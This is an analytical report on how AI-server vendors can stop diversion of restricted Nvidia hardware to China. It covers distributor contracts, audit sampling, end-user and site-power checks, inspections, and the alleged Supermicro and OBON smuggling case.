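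In that case, the badge belongs to Fcloud, a joint venture that Sharetronic set up in 2024, rather than to Sharetronic itself. Fcloud is an Nvidia cloud partner, but Nvidia says Fcloud needs approval from both governments before it acquires any H200 servers. A badge in China also doesn't imply access to restricted chips, because Nvidia has long used partners there to distribute lower-end hardware that the controls never covered, as The Wire China points out. A seller shown a badge should therefore ask which company holds it and which products it covers.

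| Company | Nvidia status | Action by US authorities |
|---|---|---|
| RiCloud AI | Preferred partner | None; no accusation against it or its parent |
| Aivres | Elite partner | Not on the Entity List; officials reportedly looking into its business |
| Megaspeed | Approved within four days; on the "no sell" list since June 2025 | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026 |
| Sharetronic | Its joint venture Fcloud is a cloud partner | None reported |

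A partner badge may still be useful, since Nvidia says its compliance team evaluates partners first. An applicant that Nvidia has rejected deserves extra scrutiny. But another seller cannot tell from the badge what Nvidia examined or when. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, as Zhao, Wee and colleagues report in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*. How reassuring his statement is depends on how thoroughly Nvidia checked its customers.

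Vendors may also hold different information about the same buyer. In February 2025, Dell stopped selling to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was an official Nvidia cloud partner, because it was worried about diversion. Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, adds that Aperia denies wrongdoing. A vendor can learn some of this by asking on its application form whether any supplier has suspended the applicant in the past five years, and why. A false answer would give the vendor grounds to end the contract.

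### What the contract should require

Vendors rarely publish their distribution contracts. Nvidia came close to describing a term when it told Tom's Hardware that customers are "under express instructions" not to provide controlled servers, support or service without US approval. An instruction of this kind states the duty but gives the vendor no means of finding out whether anybody obeys it. A useful contract needs several further terms:

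- **Resale limits.** The distributor may sell restricted products only to the resellers and end users the vendor has approved, and the end user may not pass them on without written consent. Flying Tiger accepted a ban on resale, which evidently did not stop it. The ban's main value is that the vendor can stop deliveries and claim damages without first proving a crime.
- **The same duties for resellers.** A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so a vendor usually has no claim against a reseller it never dealt with. The distributor must therefore write the same terms into its own contracts, and the vendor should ask for signed copies. These terms should include the vendor's refusal list, so that a company in Megaspeed's position cannot simply order from the next seller.
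- **Reports of who bought what.** Every month the distributor reports the serial number of each server sold, the reseller, the end user, the delivery address and the date.
- **Audit rights.** The vendor may inspect sales files, payment records and stock at short notice, at the distributor and at its resellers. The right should outlast the contract, ideally by the five years for which BIS requires exporters to keep records.
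- **Notice of changes.** The distributor reports new owners, directors and major lenders before they take effect where it can, and the vendor may hold orders without penalty while it asks questions.

The monthly reports allow a simple stock check. If a distributor starts the month with 10 servers, receives 130 and reports selling 90, there should be 50 in its warehouse, and someone can count them. In the Taiwan case, such a count might have raised questions about the servers that Supermicro's system showed at Albatron.

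Distributors have good reason to object to these reports, because their customer list is one of their main assets and a vendor that also sells directly could use it to take their customers. The vendor can promise to keep the names within its compliance team and to compensate the distributor if they leak. While AI servers remain scarce, most distributors will probably accept the reports to keep their supply.

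Collecting the names also makes it harder for the vendor to claim ignorance later, even if nobody reads the reports. Carlson and Huneke warn in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* that US law generally combines what a company's employees know. A salesperson who knows that a reseller is new and an accountant who knows that it paid from Hong Kong may together give the company knowledge that neither has alone. A vendor that asks for reports needs somebody with the time and authority to read them.

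### Auditing the sales files

The September 2024 Senate staff report on American chips in Russian weapons recommended that chipmakers audit every distributor's export controls every year. An audit official at one of the four companies in the report had told the staff that distributor audits were "not difficult" and "scripted", according to Carlson and Huneke. The company said it intended to audit its distributors' end-user assessments in 2024, including whom they sold to and under what procedures. It is unclear whether those audits took place or what the four companies have changed since.

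Carlson and Huneke, a consultant and a lawyer who specialise in compliance, doubt that auditing every distributor yearly would help. They assume that a few bad actors account for much of the diversion, so easy audits of everyone would barely affect it, and they would focus on the riskiest distributors instead. But a vendor may not know which distributors those are. In 2023 Texas Instruments received a tip about a customer of its largest distributor, which it presumably trusted. The choice is less stark for makers of AI servers than for makers of ordinary chips, because a server maker has fewer distributors, each with fewer and much larger sales, and could probably afford to audit them all thoroughly.

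The auditor should build the list of sales from the vendor's shipping records, because a distributor that supplies the list could leave sales out. The auditor then chooses which files to inspect and gives the distributor little notice of the selection. In each file, the names, addresses, serial numbers and dates should agree across the order, the end-user certificate, the invoice, the delivery note and the payment. The file should also record any red flag and how the distributor resolved it. A file is faulty if any of this is missing or contradictory.

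If a share *p* of the files is faulty and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one faulty file is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs to check 59 files if 5% are faulty and 299 if 1% are.

These figures assume a large number of files. If a distributor has made only 200 AI server sales and ten are faulty, the auditor needs a sample of 51. If only two are faulty, the auditor needs 155 and might as well read all 200.

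Forged files weaken the calculation much more. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty file on opening it, but a careful forger makes the names, dates and addresses agree. If the auditor recognises only a share *q* of faulty files, the formula should use *p* × *q* in place of *p*.

| Share of faulty files the auditor recognises | Sample needed if 5% are faulty | Sample needed if 1% are faulty |
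|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 299 |
| Half | 119 | 598 |
| One in five | 299 | 1,497 |
| None | No sample is enough | No sample is enough |

If 5% of files are faulty and an auditor can recognise one in five of those, a sample of 59 has only a 45% chance of turning up a problem, so it is usually better to examine fewer files more closely. Carlson and Huneke point out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are statements by the party under suspicion, which will not admit to diversion. An auditor learns more by asking the other party to each document, such as the bank, the freight company or the landlord, whether it is genuine.

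Random sampling also gives a sale of one server the same chance of selection as a sale of 130. If a distributor has 1,000 sales worth $200 million in total, and one of them is worth $50 million, a random sample of 59 files has only a 5.9% chance of including that sale. Auditors can instead use monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars rather than files. They list all the sales, count through the $200 million, and pull the file for the sale that each 3.4 millionth dollar falls in ($200 million divided by 59). Any sale above $3.4 million is then certain to be in the sample.

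Sampling by value can miss a smuggler who splits an order into small ones. The auditor should therefore first add together all sales to the same reseller, end user or delivery address, and sample based on the totals. A smaller random sample of the remaining files covers what this method misses. The vendor can also pick some high-risk files, such as a reseller's first large order or a sale that a manager approved against advice.

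The files record only the sales that went ahead, so the auditor should also ask for records of refused orders. If a distributor has sold hundreds of AI servers and never refused an order, either its customers are unusually honest or its checks are weak. If the contract permits, the vendor could also test those checks by sending invented enquiries from fake front companies. Out of ten enquiries, a distributor that detects 20% would catch two on average, and one that detects 60% would catch six. If the vendor required at least five detections to pass, the weaker distributor would pass about 3% of the time and the stronger one would fail about 17% of the time. Ten enquiries would thus give the vendor a rough measure of how well the distributor checks customers, which old files cannot provide.

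### Between audits

Annual audits leave long gaps, and in the Taiwan case 66 servers allegedly left the island within about a month. Some events should therefore trigger an immediate review, including a change of owner or general manager, a supplier's decision to suspend the distributor, or a jump in orders that demand from the distributor's known customers cannot explain. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a similar mismatch at Megaspeed, which was importing more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

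Carlson and Huneke recommend plotting sales before and after each change in export rules to see which new customers "picked up the slack". The licence rule of November 2026 is an obvious case for this check because it gives smugglers a reason to move their orders from Singapore and Malaysia to Taiwan and Japan. A Taiwanese distributor whose orders double in early 2027 may have won legitimate customers, but the vendor should find out who those customers are before it ships.

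If a review finds a diverted sale, the vendor should hold all restricted products bound for that distributor, not only those for the customer involved, until it knows how the sale got through. It should also consider telling the authorities early. 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker, had named a firm belonging to Greg Lui, the California businessman charged with smuggling, as an "authorized partner" on its website. Lui has pleaded not guilty. According to CBS News, 2CRSi told shareholders in November 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about "a customer that we ourselves had reported to the authorities". Prosecutors have not accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

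## Checking the customer behind the distributor

A distributor whose owners and records raise no concerns can still sell to a bad customer, because its next order may come from someone it has never dealt with. The vendor therefore also needs to check each order before shipping the servers.

Suppose a server maker receives an order for 40 eight-GPU B300 servers, worth about $20 million, from a distributor in Taiwan that it has supplied for 20 years. The distributor is buying for a local reseller, whose customer is a three-year-old Japanese company that plans to rent out computing power from a data centre near Osaka. Shipping to Taiwan or Japan does not by itself require a licence, so BIS will probably not see the order before the servers ship.

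### Red flags for advanced chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags for AI chips and servers to the agency's general list. The table's right-hand column, which is not part of the guidance, shows the company in an indirect sale where each flag is most likely to appear.

| | Red flag | Where to look in an indirect sale |
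|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Reseller, end user |
| 2 | It received some before then and far more since | Distributor |
| 3 | It has a residential address, names no other place of use, and orders too many chips for personal use | Reseller |
| 4 | It has little or no presence online, or the English and other versions of its website differ suspiciously | Reseller, end user |
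| 5 | The final delivery address is unknown, or the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is unclear | Distributor buying for stock |
| 6 | The consignee is a freight forwarder, mail centre, bank or other firm with no obvious need for the chips | Reseller |
| 7 | The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a company on a US restricted-party list | Any |
| 8 | The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | End user |
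| 9 | The purchaser is in a country that needs a licence | Any |
| 10 | The data centre cannot or will not confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | End user's data centre |
| 11 | A cloud provider cannot or will not confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | End user |

Almost every buyer fits at least one of the first two flags. Demand has grown so fast since October 2022 that most companies with AI servers either bought their first ones after that date or have bought many more since. In the example, the distributor fits the second flag and the reseller probably fits the first. A seller that follows BIS's guidance literally must therefore ask further questions about nearly every order. Several of the other flags can distinguish a smuggler from a start-up, which these two can't.

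BIS also lists steps for sellers to take, but mainly for new customers and especially for those outside Country Group A:1, a list of partner countries that includes Japan but not Taiwan. The steps therefore mostly don't cover a distributor that the vendor has supplied for 20 years. The agency's list of details worth collecting on any sale partly fills this gap. A buyer that will resell the goods should give the next customer's name and address, and one buying for stock should say how likely it is to re-export them. The buyer should also promise to pass the US rules on to its own customers. BIS presents these as best practices and doesn't require them.

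Thea Kendler, a former BIS official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, said after the guidance came out that "the onus is now on companies" to be more vigilant (Export Compliance Daily, *Former BIS Official Chip Guidance Signals Significant Increase in Compliance Expectations*, 2025).

After BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies abroad, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised exporters to consider the headquarters and ultimate parent of both the immediate customer and the end user. BIS's November 2026 rule made a data centre's refusal to provide information a red flag. A supplier that ships to a foreign data centre without a licence must now also tell the recipient in writing that it needs BIS's permission if it later switches to serving restricted companies on a large scale. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For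 Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can bring a project under the rule, even in an allied country.

### Naming the end user

The check has six steps. At each one the vendor asks for evidence, and then tests it with somebody who didn't supply it.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Who can forge it | Independent test |
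|---|---|---|---|
| Name the end user | End-user certificate, business licence, contact details | Reseller, end user, or a stranger using a real company's name | Contact the company through details found elsewhere |
| Screen it | Legal names in the local script, former names, addresses, directors | End user, by leaving a name out | Company register, then the official US lists |
| Trace its owners | Ownership chart up to the ultimate parent | End user, or a shareholder fronting for somebody else | Company and lenders' registers, trade records |
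| Find the money | Bank statements, loan agreements, audited accounts | End user, or a friendly lender | The bank, and the reseller's own receipts |
| Compare the order with the business | Customer contracts, staff numbers, planned workloads | End user and its supposed customers | Public filings, and calls to those customers |
| Confirm the site | Lease, power contract, written confirmation from the data centre | End user, or an employee of the data centre | The data centre's management |

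An end-user certificate identifies someone to investigate and sue, but doesn't prove much else. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged three people over alleged fraud involving more than $390 million. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* reports that prosecutors accuse two of them of deceiving Dell and Supermicro with false declarations about end use, including a promise that servers bought in 2024 would not go to unauthorised third parties. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that US authorities are unlikely to accept a certificate as sufficient when other facts point to a high probability of diversion.

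In the Los Angeles case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, Supermicro was the upstream seller, and the defendants' company, ALX Solutions, named a Singapore firm called Metacarbon as the end user. BIS could not find Metacarbon at its stated address, but the agency apparently looked only after the chips had left the United States. Anyone who had visited the address or sent a courier there before the sale could have learned the same thing.

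ALX itself matched several warning signs that BIS later published. According to the Department of Justice, it was founded shortly after the licence requirement began, and at least 21 of its shipments went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Supermicro may not have seen where those shipments went, because ALX was the exporter and the shipping papers were ALX's.

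The other case involved an order of about $170 million. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The order stopped when Nvidia's staff in Thailand learned that the named end user knew nothing about it. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia was not the company taking the order, so a chip designer can evidently check the end user behind a server maker's customer when it wants to.

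The company named in the Thai case evidently existed, so a search of the restricted-party lists might well have found nothing, and its line of business might have looked suitable. Those checks would have been run on an innocent company. Only contacting the company itself was likely to expose the lie. The contact details need to come from a public register or directory, since those on the order form may lead to the smuggler. It is also safer to speak to a director who isn't named in the paperwork.

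Calling the named end user exposes a distributor that has used a real company's name without its knowledge, and a site visit exposes one that has invented a customer. Neither check works if the end user is part of the scheme, as Flying Tiger allegedly was in Taiwan, because it would confirm the order when asked.

### Screening the name and tracing the owners

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends screening an end user against the Entity List, the US Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List (people BIS has barred from exporting), the Unverified List (foreign firms whose good faith BIS could not establish), and the Military End-User List. It suggests that exporters use automated platforms, such as WireScreen's, to search corporate filings for hidden links to listed companies, but cautions that a platform with incomplete or outdated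 data may miss a sophisticated buyer.

For the Japanese company in the example, the vendor should search for the Japanese name as well as the English one, along with earlier names, directors and addresses. A three-year-old company has had little time to attract attention, so the search will usually find no problems, and that result means much less than it would for an older company.

The vendor traces the customer's ownership as it would a distributor's. If a Hong Kong company owns 70% of the Japanese firm and has no parent elsewhere, the servers need a licence that BIS would presumably refuse, even though the vendor's own customer is Taiwanese. A front company's organisers can avoid this by having a Japanese citizen hold the shares on their behalf. The register would then name only that person, but the source of the money for the servers may still reveal the organisers.

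Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of enhanced customer check as "medium" in effectiveness, which means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can evade it. The rating is their judgement, which they did not test.

### Whose money and what business

Suppose the Japanese company's accounts show revenue of $3 million a year. It needs $20 million for the servers and more for the building and the electricity. A bank loan, an investment fund or advance payments from customers could explain the gap. The vendor should ask for the loan agreement or the investors' names, and for the customer's written permission to confirm them with its bank, since banks rarely discuss a client without it. If the customer refuses permission, the vendor has a reason to hold the order.

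Next, the vendor should find out who paid the reseller. In the ALX case, the Department of Justice reports that ALX received no payments from the companies to which it purportedly exported its goods, and was paid instead by companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Comparing the names on the incoming transfers with those on the end-user certificates would have revealed the mismatch. In an indirect sale, only the reseller has those records, so the distributor must collect them before it places the order.

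Advance payments need closer scrutiny than loans. They are an ordinary way to finance a data centre, but if a Chinese company has prepaid for most of the servers, BIS may regard that company as the purchaser.

The vendor can then compare the order with the company's business. A property company ordering hundreds of AI chips clearly fails this check, but a cloud start-up has good reason to order 40 AI servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparisons of this kind "low" in effectiveness because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose stated business fits the order. The vendor can learn more by asking who the start-up's own customers are, what they need the servers for, and whether any of them has signed a contract.

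Since November 2026 the vendor has also had a legal reason to check the end customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the computing power of a B300 chip at about 54,000 TPP, so 223 chips, which fit in 28 servers, pass the 12 million TPP threshold for data centres that serve restricted companies. The 40 servers in the example contain 320 chips with about 17.3 million TPP, so the sale needs a licence if the vendor knows that companies headquartered in China will get access to more than about 70% of that capacity. The 70% limit may be lower in practice, because computing power at linked data centres also counts towards the threshold.

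In this sale, the vendor must obtain the data centre's customer checks, but the data centre is three companies away, beyond the distributor and the reseller. The distributor and reseller may each need the same information, since the same rule covers re-exports and transfers of the servers.

### Whether the site could run the servers

AI servers need so much electricity that it is difficult to fake a site that can run them. BIS's Red Flag 10 is based on this, and the agency advises sellers to ask the data centre for a written statement that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run that type of server. It also recommends confirming the statement through a visit or a certified outside auditor.

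The Taiwan order is a useful example. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kW at full load. That figure is for planning, so a vendor should use the data sheet for the exact model.

130 servers × 14 kW = 1,820 kW, or about 1.8 MW

Cooling and electrical losses commonly add between a fifth and a half, bringing the total to between 2.2 and 2.7 MW. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because an error of 2 kW per server in either direction changes the figure before cooling only to about 1.6 or 2.1 MW. A room with a few hundred kilowatts couldn't power the servers under any of these assumptions.

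The test has to use the whole order, because the first delivery may be too small to reveal a problem. Its two servers would have needed only 28 kW, which many ordinary server rooms can supply, but the first two deliveries together contained 66 servers, which would have needed 924 kW.

Documents about a site differ greatly in what they prove, even when they are genuine:

| Document | What it proves | What it leaves open |
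|---|---|---|
| Quotation for space | The data centre offered a room at a price | Whether anybody accepted the offer |
| Lease | The end user may occupy the room for a period | How much power the room has, unless the lease gives a figure |
| Power contract | The site has a supply of a stated size from a stated date | Whether other equipment already uses it, and whether these servers will ever arrive |
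| Data centre's written statement | Someone there confirms the tenancy and the capacity | Whether that person had authority to sign, or was honest |

In the Taiwan case, even a real lease would not have been enough without evidence that at least 1.8 MW of power was committed to Flying Tiger. The written statement that BIS recommends might also have been unreliable, because one of the accused was a project manager at the data centre company. Vendors should therefore choose whom to ask, and write to the data centre's finance or legal department as well as to the person the customer introduces.

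The guidance also tells sellers to give extra scrutiny to data centres with more than 10 MW of capacity for advanced servers, since those could train large AI models for restricted companies. About 714 servers drawing 14 kW each would use 10 MW, not counting cooling. The 130 servers in Taiwan needed less than a fifth of that power. A vendor that examined only large sites could have let the order through, so vendors should compare every site's capacity with the order.

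A well-funded smuggler can pass this test with genuine power documents by renting a suitable room and leaving it empty. At an assumed $150 per kW a month for space with power, a room for 130 servers costs about $273,000 a month, or $1.6 million for half a year. That is only 2.5% of the gap between Chinese and American prices for the same servers, which would be about $65 million. The smuggler would, however, have to sign a contract with a landlord who could later be a witness. Checking power documents will mostly catch smugglers who are careless or short of money.

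### Nvidia's tighter checks in 2026

Nvidia's existing checks had not stopped the Taiwan order. Chen (2026) reported in Digitimes on 1 July that the Supermicro smuggling investigations had reportedly pushed Nvidia to tighten its checks on AI servers again. The clearest public sign is the new whitelist that Nvidia reportedly drew up that month.

Nvidia's whitelist probably makes it harder for a new front company to get approval. It does less to stop an approved company from buying for somebody else, as Flying Tiger allegedly did. The Thai order failed because someone checked that particular sale with the company named in it. A whitelist can't check individual sales, since approval normally comes before the order and may be months old by the time the servers ship. The whitelist would be more effective if Nvidia also confirmed each large order with the end user and asked again who was paying.

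### Delay, false alarms and the distributor's customer list

If a look-through check delays a $20 million shipment by two weeks, interest on the stock at 8% comes to about $61,000, or 0.3% of the price. The vendor can usually avoid this cost by starting the check when the order arrives, because AI servers are scarce and customers wait months for them. In the Taiwan case, about four months passed between Flying Tiger's declaration and the first delivery, so there was plenty of time for another month of questions.

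False alarms may be the bigger problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a vendor's indirect orders come from front companies, and that the check flags 60% of those and 10% of honest orders. Out of 1,000 orders, it would flag 12 from front companies and 98 from honest buyers, so only about one flagged order in nine would come from a front company. A vendor that refused every flagged order would turn away many companies just for being young. The vendor should follow up on a flag, for example by asking to speak to the customer's bank, and refuse the order only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

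Checking customers is hardest for smaller firms, and they may get little help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. A reseller with five employees can't easily work out how to trace a Japanese start-up's investors, so a vendor that wants a proper check may have to do it itself.

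Distributors are likely to object to naming their customers, as they would to monthly sales reports, because the vendor could take the customer. But many technology vendors already run "deal registration" schemes, in which a reseller names its customer in return for a better price or protection from rival resellers. A vendor could offer the same protection for names it collects for compliance.

Existing contracts may not give the vendor a right to information about the distributor's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer makes this point about data centres' contracts with their customers, and it probably applies to many distribution agreements too. Until those agreements change, the vendor's main leverage is its ability to refuse to ship.

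To avoid the dispute, the distributor could give the customer's name, bank records and lease to an independent auditor, who would tell the vendor only whether the order passed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors and screening platforms for this work, but no such scheme exists yet. The arrangement also carries a legal risk, because a vendor that arranges to hear only "pass" or "fail" could appear to be deliberately avoiding information about the customer. The auditor would at least have to report every red flag.

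The November 2026 rule limits the arrangement further for sales to foreign data centres. The exporter must "obtain and be able to provide" enough information about the data centre's customer checks, so it can't leave all of that information with an auditor. The auditor could still withhold the customer's prices and the names of its purchasing staff, which a rival salesperson would probably want most.

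## Inspecting the site where the servers are meant to be

A smuggler with enough money can pass every paperwork check by renting a suitable room and leaving it empty. To catch this, someone has to visit the declared address after delivery and look for the servers. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors say the accused prepared for such visits by filling warehouses with thousands of fake servers.

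### What an inspector does

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that, before the inspector travels, the company holding the servers send its export licence, the end-use statement, a list of the machines with serial numbers, a rack plan and delivery logs. The company also sends the names and credentials of the people who will show the inspector round. The inspector uses these documents to work out what the building should contain. A vendor's inspector should also bring the vendor's own shipping records, because a buyer that has resold 50 servers can leave them off its list.

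Licence applications and export filings show the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the quantity shipped over time, but not what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS does require logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted sites in advance. Even without an inventory list, an inspector can often tell that a building is far too small for the order.

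On arrival, the inspector checks the people present against the credentials sent earlier, then picks serial numbers at random and looks for those machines. The sample should come from the list of serial numbers, because a sample of the servers on show cannot reveal missing ones. The inspector also compares the racks with the site's inventory database.

A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence because anyone can move the sticker. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check for tampering as well, and to test whether the equipment works. *Attestation* is a slower but stronger test, in which a chip that is switched on proves its identity with a secret key built into it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the machines by serial number and confirming the results with attestation.

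Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 servers and sends a fifth of them to China. If the missing servers leave gaps, an inspector who looks for 14 servers, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If the buyer fills each gap with a replica bearing the right serial number sticker, checking all 1,000 stickers would reveal nothing, but switching on the same 14 machines would give the inspector about a 96% chance of finding at least one replica. At an hour per machine, two people could test all 14 in a day.

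The inspector photographs the machines, with the time and place recorded in each image, and saves screenshots of the inventory. The written report lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and the recommended follow-up. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing all this in a BIS database. A vendor can also keep its own file, so that the next inspector can see whether the same boxes have been in the same place for six months.

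### Visits, fixed cameras and video walkthroughs

Inspectors can also work remotely, by watching permanently installed cameras or by directing a staff member who carries one around the site. The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements of effectiveness.

| Method | Rating | Main cost | How a site could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Travel and skilled staff | Replica servers, false credentials |
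| Fixed cameras | Medium | Installation, then little | Synthetic video, replicas in view of the camera |
| Directed walkthrough | Medium | A few hours of staff time | Synthetic video, replicas that nobody touches |

Arms inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The newer danger is that software can replace the live picture with a convincing fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend an encrypted stream that the auditor controls, a certificate in each camera's hardware to prove which device took the footage, and cameras placed so that each is visible to another. A laser curtain, which senses movement around the guarded items, would give a forger a second system to defeat.

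The main protection in a video walkthrough is unpredictability. The auditor asks the staff to hold up a newly issued code, turn down a particular aisle or open a rack that nobody has mentioned before. These requests make a recording useless and a synthetic video harder to produce, but they do not expose replica servers. The auditor cannot lift a server or tug a cable over video, so they should also ask the staff to start the machine and run a command on it.

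One advantage of cameras over a site visit is that they can record a lorry taking the servers away on days when no visitor is there, provided somebody reviews the footage.

Avellar and Grunewald would reserve site visits for high-risk exports because visits take so much labour. Labour is a serious constraint for BIS, but less so for a company selling AI servers. If we assume a visit costs $20,000 in fees and travel, that is 0.1% of the value of a $20 million order.

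Inspections mostly confirm or refute what the buyer has declared. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its reliance on routine visits to facilities contributed to its missing a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A vendor can similarly compare all of a customer's purchases with the customer's total known space.

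### The $2.5 billion Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a Supermicro co-founder, a director and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname in the Taiwan case. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang have not been tried.

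The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro shipped the machines, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

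Supermicro sold directly to Company-1, which claimed to be the end user. It could ask Company-1 for any document and visit its premises, which is the access a look-through check tries to get in an indirect sale. The alleged scheme still ran for about two years.

Press accounts often confuse the value of the servers Company-1 bought with the value of those allegedly diverted to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but the Justice Department's release gives no total for the whole period. The amount diverted could therefore be anything from about a fifth of the purchases to nearly all of them.

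The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one customer, Company-1, supplied one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025.

### Audits, holds and dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed Company-1 early. The table follows the indictment's chronology as reported in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) and adds the Justice Department's account of the shipments and the last inspection.

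| Date | Check | What happened next, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro audited Company-1 and paused shipments after a rapid rise in sales | Shipments later resumed |
| April 2025 | Supermicro paused shipments again | It soon lifted the hold; at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May |
| August 2025 | Supermicro ordered another review | Sun prepared for it by staging dummy servers; Company-1 paid for an auditor's off-site entertainment |
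| Several days later | BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold was still in force in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspected the stored servers | Sun and another broker relabelled dummy servers for the visit |

Bloomberg's reporting offers a clue to the spring surge. Import records show a steep rise in April and May 2025 for the company it believes to be Company-1, just before the US government expected to start requiring permits for chip sales to Thailand. Buyers can have innocent reasons for rushing to beat a new rule, but such a rush is a bad time to release a hold on a customer whose growth has already prompted an audit.

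According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and weaken the reviews. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors also say Chang helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

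The compliance team evidently knew which customer to worry about, but it seems to have lacked the authority to keep a hold in place. Liaw was a cofounder and sat on the board, and *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he owned 2.6% of the company. An employee who stopped shipments to a favoured customer was therefore opposing him.

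The dummies were non-working physical copies of Supermicro's servers. Before the December inspection, Sun and the other broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then moved them onto the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald note that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who had received a list of credentials in advance might have spotted this. The clearest evidence came from surveillance cameras in the warehouse, which filmed the relabelling before the inspectors arrived.

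Switching on one randomly chosen machine would have exposed the dummy servers. A warehouse may lack the power to run a thousand AI servers at once, but it can probably start one at a time.

The story that the servers were in storage was also suspicious. If a company writes off $510 million of servers over five years, they cost it $8.5 million a month whether they run or not. A genuine cloud company might store them for a few weeks while it finishes a building, but it would want to start using them quickly.

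### OBON and the missing 100 megawatts

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it in May 2026 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement or business relationship with OBON or Supermicro. As of that month, US authorities had charged neither company, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026).

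OBON had a respectable public profile. In 2024 it announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre to launch Siam AI, which became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, who used to run OBON, says Siam AI had no part in any smuggling.

Bloomberg found OBON's telephone number disconnected, and building staff turned a reporter away from OBON's official address. The visit took place after the indictment, so it is weak evidence of what a Supermicro inspector would have found in 2024.

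US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed the problem without a visit, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. They say OBON's purchases would have needed about 100 MW of data centre space, which the company did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a site of that size would have been hard to overlook.

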